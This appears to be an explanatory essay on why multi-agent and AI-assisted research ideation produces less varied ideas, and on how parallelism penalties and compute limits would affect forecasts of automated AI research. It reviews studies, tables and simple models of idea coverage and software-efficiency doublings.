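Some systems have several AI agents discuss an idea, in the hope that together they will think of more. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning. In each session, a few agents talked for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. Most agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and differed only in their assigned roles. Each arrangement of agents ran 50 times per topic.

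They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which resembles the effective number of ideas but takes account of partial similarity. For *n* proposals, it uses the table of similarities between every pair, divided by *n*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, which describe how the variation is shared among different directions, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the proposals are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. Like breadth, it can be low without any duplication. Fifty different proposals would score only about 3.5 if each pair had a similarity of 0.8, which is quite possible for proposals on the same topic.

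| Roles the agents played | Vendi score, all topics together | Overall quality, out of 10 | Workability, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| A mixture of senior and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers with no separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

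The simulated students had the most varied ideas, and the language model that graded the ideas rated theirs the most workable. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that authority makes agents agree too soon. In transcripts with a leader, collaborators often began by praising or building on what someone had just said, and they almost never disagreed.

But the table doesn't fit that explanation well, since groups with an explicit leader came second. When the same researchers kept the discussion equal and changed only the agents' supposed seniority, the senior agents' proposals were slightly more varied than the junior ones'. Telling an agent to act as an expert doesn't seem to narrow its ideas by itself. The order and form of the discussion probably matter too, but the experiments don't clearly show which features are responsible.

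Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the average Vendi score within a topic only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report that variety per agent fell by more than half. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because each session produced one proposal however many agents took part. There was little reason to expect 50 sessions with seven agents to yield more than twice as many kinds of proposal as 50 sessions with three.

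Better models also don't necessarily have more varied ideas. In the same study, models with heavier *alignment* training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answers people want, tended to produce proposals that were more alike but not much better. This training may well concentrate the search distribution, since it rewards a model for preferring some answers to others. But commercial models differ in many other ways, and their developers rarely publish enough detail to isolate the effect of alignment training.

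### Prompts, starting points and mixed models

The software around a model can greatly change how varied its ideas are. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, compared two frameworks for solving machine-learning problems with OpenAI's o3 model. With AIDE, 70% of the first attempts used one of two familiar methods. With the other framework, 68% used one of the four most common methods. The second framework showed the model its earlier attempts, told it to try something different, and asked for simple solutions first and more complicated ones later.

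Asking AI for bolder ideas can make them less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of consumer products rather than research, found that an agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder produced a much less varied collection. Each idea became less ordinary, but the ideas seem to have changed in similar ways. Assigning the model different personas or practical constraints increased variety. Having a person choose the problem and the AI provide only the solution also increased variety, with a diversity score of 0.739, compared with 0.575 for the bold agent. People working without AI had the most varied ideas.

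Choosing the problem may matter so much because models seldom change it, as Tang and Yang found. A thousand runs that start from the same five papers will mostly address the same question. If the runs start from different papers, those papers supply much of the variety, regardless of the model's tendencies. Letting a system search for more papers also helped somewhat. Ideas from the framework with no search were 0.265 from their starting papers on average, while Agent Laboratory's were 0.382 away, close to the human 0.410. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the least spread out of any framework's, so they moved further from the starting papers in similar directions.

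Studies disagree about how much discussion between agents helps. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), larger groups, longer discussions and more varied personas all made the ideas more diverse. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one study in which a virtual scientific community did best with eight members and intermediate diversity, and another in which three rounds of criticism were usually enough. An elaborate procedure also doesn't guarantee original ideas. When *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems, AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4 gave the least original ideas, although they were among the most feasible.

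Another option is to mix models from different companies. If the models favoured different ideas, they would rarely produce the same one. Chen, Tong and colleagues built mixed groups of simulated students from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed groups had an average Vendi score within a topic of 3.40, compared with 2.75 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics.

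In a smaller test on five topics, simulated students showed no gain, but experts from different fields showed a 34% gain. The test used only 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which tends to lower the Vendi score, so it probably understates the benefit of mixing. Even so, different models are far from independent in the ideas they produce. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from the same model were about 0.55 apart on average and ideas from different models 0.57, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The models have learned from much the same text, and their developers train them towards similar goals.

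### Does variety improve results?

A system's ideas could be less varied because it has learned which ones work. To test whether variety matters, Audran-Reiss and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions where an AI agent can win a bronze, silver or gold medal by matching good human entries. They examined 11,000 attempts by agents built on six models. For each agent, they measured how evenly the first five solutions it planned for a problem were spread over different methods.

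Agents with more varied plans won more medals. The stronger models planned an average of 3.5 different methods in their first five attempts, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones. But a stronger model might be better at both proposing different methods and carrying them out, so the variety may not be what made it succeed.

They therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with the model DeepSeek R1, repeating each ten times. They removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told the agent to propose similar ideas. The share of problems on which it planned at most two methods rose from 40% to 70%. Its medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one framework and 8.4 in another.

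Some of that drop may have a different cause, because the experiment also removed the instruction to move from simple solutions to complex ones. An agent that never tries a complex solution might win fewer medals even if it considers plenty of simple ones. The experiment is still good evidence that variety helps when nobody knows beforehand which method will work, because ten independent attempts are less likely to all fail than ten versions of one attempt. But it only concerns repetition within a single agent's work, so it doesn't show how often two agents would submit the same solution.

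The competitions also have a clear score, so an agent can try several methods and keep the best. A research proposal has no such score until someone carries it out. Most of the other studies stop at the proposal, and Tang and Yang ran only AI Scientist's idea generation, not its experiments. Two systems that start with the same proposal might diverge if their experiments go differently, or might both abandon it.

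### Rediscovery or memory?

AI systems can also repeat what people have already found. A public database lists the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and records which are still open. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they had run an AI system on 700 of the problems listed as open and settled 13. Eight of these already had published solutions that were not listed in the database, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

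The figure of eight in thirteen mainly shows that a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved, especially if few people have studied it. It doesn't show that eight in thirteen AI discoveries are rediscoveries, because finding a forgotten paper, though useful, is a literature search and not a second discovery. Anyone who claims that an AI system was first has to search for earlier solutions, which may use different terms or appear as a side remark in a paper about something else.

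When an AI system produces a proof that already exists, it is hard to know whether the discovery was independent. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone realising where it came from. To show his independence, Darwin could point to drafts older than Wallace's manuscript. The equivalent evidence for a language model would be a complete record of what it was trained on, what it looked up and what its users told it. Companies rarely publish a complete record of the training data.

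Knowing the cut-off date of a model's training data partly solves this problem. If a model trained only on text published before 2024 reaches a result first published in 2025, it can't have memorised the published version, though it could have seen an early draft or the result's main ingredients. The date proves very little if the model can search the internet or if someone who knows the answer is guiding it. Tang and Yang blocked their systems from retrieving later papers, but they couldn't remove what the models had already learned. Any knowledge of later papers should have made the systems' ideas look more like later human research, yet they still covered the next year's keywords poorly.

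### People who work with AI

Most research still involves people, whose ideas may become more alike if they all consult the same few models. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser that found this effect in fiction. Readers judged stories by writers with access to AI to be more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

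Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, looked for a similar effect in applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two of the largest American research funders. They had confidential proposals from two universities, including unsuccessful ones, and public summaries of all the grants the agencies awarded. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that there were 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards.

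One study of NSF and NIH grants estimated how much of each award summary a language model had written or revised by comparing its vocabulary with human summaries from 2021 and AI rewrites of those summaries. It then measured the average distance between each summary's embedding and those of the grants the same agency had funded the year before. Summaries with more AI involvement were closer to recent grants. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness ranking of about five percentile points for NSF awards and about four for NIH awards.

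Qian and colleagues compared different proposals by the same researcher, so their result can't simply reflect a tendency for less original people to use AI. AI-influenced prose doesn't seem to be the explanation either. When they had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021 without changing the science, the summaries' distinctiveness hardly changed. But researchers might use AI more often for routine proposals than for unusual ones, in which case AI would not be the cause. Qian and colleagues call their result an association, whereas Times Higher Education stated in its headline that language models reduce originality.

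A proposal can also resemble last year's grants without copying any of them, and the study didn't measure how many proposals duplicated each other. Its results suggest why researchers might keep using AI even if it narrows their ideas. At the NIH, high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher and about 5% more early publications, but not with more highly cited ones. At the NSF, it had no detectable association with funding or publications.

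Hao, Xu and colleagues found a similar conflict between individual and collective interests in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), which covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably doesn't explain all of the difference in papers and citations.

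Most of that research used AI to analyse data, not to suggest ideas, so the habits of chatbots can't explain the narrowing. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where it is most useful. Fewer people then work on questions with little data, even if those working on the popular ones never repeat each other's results.

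## Would a population of AGI systems face the same limits?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI systems that can do all of a researcher's work, from choosing a problem to running the experiments and judging the results. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that once such systems exist, the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years millions. The copies may achieve less than their number suggests. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

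### Which limits come from people?

Some of the limits on research come from how people organise it. Scientists hide unfinished work, crowd onto problems that bring credit, and leave most failures unpublished. Copies of one system working for one company could share everything, including failures, and would need no career incentives. In the example with ten researchers and two problems, all ten chose the same problem under the priority rule, but a company could assign seven copies to one problem and three to the other.

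Other limits would apply to any searcher, and rival companies would bring back some of the human ones.

| Limit | Copies in one company | Copies in rival companies |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about unfinished work | Mostly disappears | Remains between companies |
| Races to be first | Disappear, unless the company rewards copies for winning | Continue, for customers as well as credit |
| Unread papers and unpublished failures | Mostly disappear | Failures stay hidden from rivals |
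| Missing tools and concepts | Remain | Remain |
| Slow or expensive experiments | Remain | Remain, and companies may pay for the same ones |
| Judging an idea before trying it | Remains, but better judgement helps | Remains, but better judgement helps |

Steps that have to happen in order would also slow any searcher. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of problems, such as simulating some physical systems, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Running more copies of an AGI can't speed up such a sequence, though faster chips can.

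*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the new part of a task as the part that stays slow when AI takes over the routine work. This reasonably describes people working with AI, but AGI systems would do the new part too, and we can't assume it would take them as long as it takes people.

The search for new ideas is also limited by how well researchers can judge ideas before testing them, and more capable systems could judge them better. If a better judge picks ideas that work 2% of the time instead of 1%, each success needs half as many tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own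 product in its own field, and a system that chooses experiments better than a person can still choose mostly bad ones.

### Ten thousand copies

Coordinating copies of a model reduces duplicated work, while using different models can increase the number of ideas within reach. Suppose a model can reach 1,000 equally likely ideas, and 10,000 copies of it each pick one at random. Together they will find practically all 1,000. Now suppose there are ten models, each with 1,000 copies and its own separate set of 1,000 ideas. The chance that all 1,000 copies of a model miss a particular idea is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so each model finds about 632 ideas and the ten together find about 6,300.

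Coordination here means that no copy picks an idea another copy has already taken.

| Population of 10,000 | Ideas within reach | Found without coordination | Found with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten models with separate sets | 10,000 | about 6,300 | 10,000 |
| Ten models, with half of each set common to all ten | 5,500 | about 3,700 | 5,500 |

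Coordination prevents repeated ideas but does not expand the range of ideas the population can find. If every copy runs the same model, coordination would let 1,000 copies do what 10,000 did, but the 9,000 freed copies would have nothing new to find. Using ten different models helps much more, though less so if their ideas overlap.

The example gives each model a fixed list of ideas, whereas a real model produces some ideas often and many others rarely. Suppose half of a model's picks go to 100 common ideas and the other half are spread over a million rarer ones. Without coordination, 10,000 copies picking one idea each would find about 5,100 different ideas. If each copy had to pick an idea that no other copy had taken, they would find 10,000. Coordination can therefore bring out more of the rare ideas a model could already produce, which may look like added variety, but it can't produce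 ideas the model would never have.

The ideas a model can come up with also change as it learns. After the copies test their first 1,000 ideas, the results may lead them to another 1,000.

Copies of an AGI system should be easier to coordinate than people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experimental records, without years of training. One copy could write a research plan, divide it into a thousand parts and duplicate itself to carry them out. The shared context helps the copies follow the plan, but it also makes them likely to miss the same flaw in it.

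Nobody would coordinate copies belonging to different companies in this way. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design research, warns that separate groups using research agents could keep rediscovering the same innovations in parallel. It recommends working out which tools will appear anyway and concentrating instead on harder, longer-term problems. It also predicts that groups automating the same task will, at least for now, end up with different strategies and prompts, so they may benefit from combining their results.

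### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to fail on the same problems. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with Einstein about how to interpret it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the idea needed to solve a problem lies in a model's blind spot. Ten thousand copies of that model will still fail 30% of the time. Three models with independent blind spots will all fail only 2.7% of the time. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three models share, they will all fail about 20% of the time. Adding models helps only to the extent that their blind spots differ, and current models tend to have rather similar ideas even when different companies built them.

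In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI systems rather than from one superintelligent model. They criticize AI companies for building single models, ranking them against one another on tests, and describing the goal as a single AGI. They say varied groups have three advantages, none of which depends on the members being human.

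In models of searching communities, a varied group searches more widely and is less likely to give up on an unpopular idea too early. For example, research on bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers almost stopped after a 1954 study seemed to rule them out. A few people kept working on the idea, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. A varied group can also include both cautious and bold members, whereas one researcher finds it hard to be both. In human groups, variety also causes misunderstandings and personal conflict, which AI systems might largely avoid.

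Singer and Garzino Demo don't think that asking one model to criticise itself is enough. If its training data lacks information about a certain chemical interaction, its imagined critics will lack it too. Singer and Garzino Demo make a similar objection to *mixture-of-experts* models, which process each piece of text with only a few of their many internal parts, called experts. The developer trains all the experts together towards the same goal, so they tend to share biases.

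These are good reasons to want variety, but weaker reasons to think it must come from separate models. The ulcer case shows that somebody should have kept testing the bacterial theory. A single system could do that by reserving some copies for theories it considers unlikely, as Kitcher's sensible planner would have done with the chemists. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Hong and Page's result about varied groups, although Singer's later work with Grim found that groups of the best individuals can outperform varied groups when experience on one problem helps with similar ones.

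### Could one system supply the variety?

Singer and Garzino Demo partly concede this. They describe three ways to make AI agents differ: adding randomness to their answers, instructing them to take different perspectives, and building them from different data or designs. In their example, one copy analyses a social crisis as an economist, looking at incentives, and another as a political theorist, looking at power. They accept that giving copies different perspectives can bring some of the benefits of a varied group with only one underlying model.

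A sufficiently able system could make its copies differ much more by retraining some on old or neglected literature, giving others different instruments, and keeping groups apart so that the same early results don't influence every copy. Two copies that had spent a year on different experiments would know different things, as two human researchers would. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because developers can change a neural network much more easily than a brain. He considers AI teams' present lack of variety a severe limitation, however.

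The system could also vary the assignments. The earlier project, with ten choices and five options for each, had almost ten million possible versions. People with the same habits choose the same few versions, but a system could list them all and give each copy a different one, even if the copies all had the same favourites.

This works only for options the system can list. If the best method is a sixth option it has never considered, going through all ten million versions won't reveal it. The system can sometimes discover such a gap through experiments, when none of the listed options can explain a result. One system could therefore supply most of the variety it needs in a field where tests are quick and cheap, such as parts of programming. Where each test takes years, it might spend its whole budget testing what it already believes before it learns that it was wrong.

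A system that built a hundred very different successors would satisfy both sides, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as one system. The practical question is whether a single developer can deliberately create the differences that independent developers would create by accident. Accidental differences may cover gaps nobody knew about, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The parallelism penalty in forecasts

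Anyone forecasting automated AI research has to make an assumption about λ, and a value below 1 is often called a *parallelism penalty*. If automation gave a field 1,000 times as many researchers and nothing else held them back, progress would be 1,000 times as fast with a λ of 1, about 32 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and about 4 times as fast with a λ of 0.2.

Eth and Davidson's ballpark forecast is much closer to the low end. They expect automated researchers to contribute orders of magnitude more thinking than people do now, but guess that AI software would double in efficiency every month or two instead of every six, a speed-up of three to six times. If the amount of thinking rose a hundredfold and nothing else changed, that speed-up would correspond to a λ of about 0.24 to 0.39. They don't derive their guess this way, and it may also allow for limited computing power.

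Their main question is whether progress would then keep accelerating. In their simplest model, one AGI writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, the AGIs need a month and a half, and progress accelerates.

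The model has no parallelism penalty, so two AGIs write twice as many papers as one. With a λ of 0.5, two AGIs would write only 1.4 papers a month. Three papers would take them 2.1 months, longer than the first doubling, and the acceleration would disappear. Acceleration in this example requires a λ above about 0.58.

For real AI research, Forethought uses a quantity called *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the idea production function from earlier,

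*r* = λ / (1 − φ)

so estimates of *r* from past research already include whatever penalty human researchers paid. An estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and the central estimates for four other kinds of software run from 0.8 to 3.5.

If *r* stays the same, λ affects how quickly progress accelerates but not whether it does. Each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before.

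| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.7 months |
| 0.75 | 71% | 3.3 months |
| 0.5 | 79% | 4.4 months |
| 0.2 | 91% | 6.8 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. Even a severe penalty delays that gain by only about four months, because the calculation assumes the penalty is the same for AI systems as it was for people.

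A population of AGI systems may not face the same limits. Suppose the estimate of 1.4 for *r* is right and human researchers had a λ of 0.75. If copies of a model repeat one another more than people do and have a λ of 0.5, *r* falls to 0.93, and progress slows instead of accelerating. If they coordinate better than people and have a λ of 0.9, *r* rises to 1.68. This forecast therefore depends more on how the copies' λ compares with that of human researchers than on the human value itself.

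Cunningham and colleagues also combine the penalty with the growing difficulty of finding ideas into a single measure, the return to research. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their figures, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

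Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers' work. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point, compounded.

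This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If copies had half the return of past research, the required gain would double to about 31%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the required gain 7%, below the 9% average. The gain per point could also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase and don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

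Trammell objects to assuming any constant λ, because this implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as we like. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to build and test one improvement before starting on the next. He argues that only a limited number of researchers can contribute at once with current tools. If that limit is 10,000, another million researchers will add nothing until somebody improves the tools, for example with a simulator that lets people test several changes to the factory together.

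Growth after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without bound, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automation may speed up growth without ever causing an explosion. Trammell expects the limit to rise a lot at first because copies can share information easily, but nobody has measured how it would grow afterwards.

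He also points out that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, because each copy could become better at choosing experiments, a skill that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls "research taste". A model that treats automation only as an increase in the number of researchers leaves this out.

To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see how many agents can work together before additional ones start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. It would also help to compare copies of one model with a mixture of models, since a group of copies might stop improving for lack of ideas, however well it was organised.

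### Would computing power run out first?

Even perfectly coordinated and varied researchers need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If automation multiplied researchers but not chips, a shortage of computing power could hold them back long before they ran out of ideas.

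How much a large population of AGI systems would speed up research depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Suppose the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed. If researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, and researchers account for a third of the effort, total research effort might rise tenfold (1,000 to the power of ⅓). If it is harder to replace one with the other, total effort might never more than double, however many researchers there are. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, it won't rise at all.

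Nobody knows which of these is closest. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a fixed supply of chips might not stop progress. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work more on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models. They could also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a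 thousandth of the computing power. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 when the number of chips is fixed. If there is no parallelism penalty, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before at the bottom of this range, and about 30% less time at the top.

But some improvements work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others in which the efficiency of the initial training stage improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

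*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. Small experiments might also fail to identify methods that help only large models.

This problem may be smaller than past research suggests. Researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they knew bigger computers were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

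Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought suggests using part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Its researchers would still have to wait for each model to finish training before learning from it, but the waits would get shorter.

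A shortage of computing power also makes duplicate experiments matter more than duplicate ideas. If ten copies independently think of the same experiment, little is wasted unless they all run it, which takes computing time that could have tested nine other ideas. A company short of chips would therefore gain a lot from having copies compare plans before testing them, and less from adding copies, unless the new ones proposed better experiments than those already waiting.

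Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling the researchers alone, computing power would probably be the tighter limit. If even doubling both helped little, a shortage of computing power alone could not explain the small gain.
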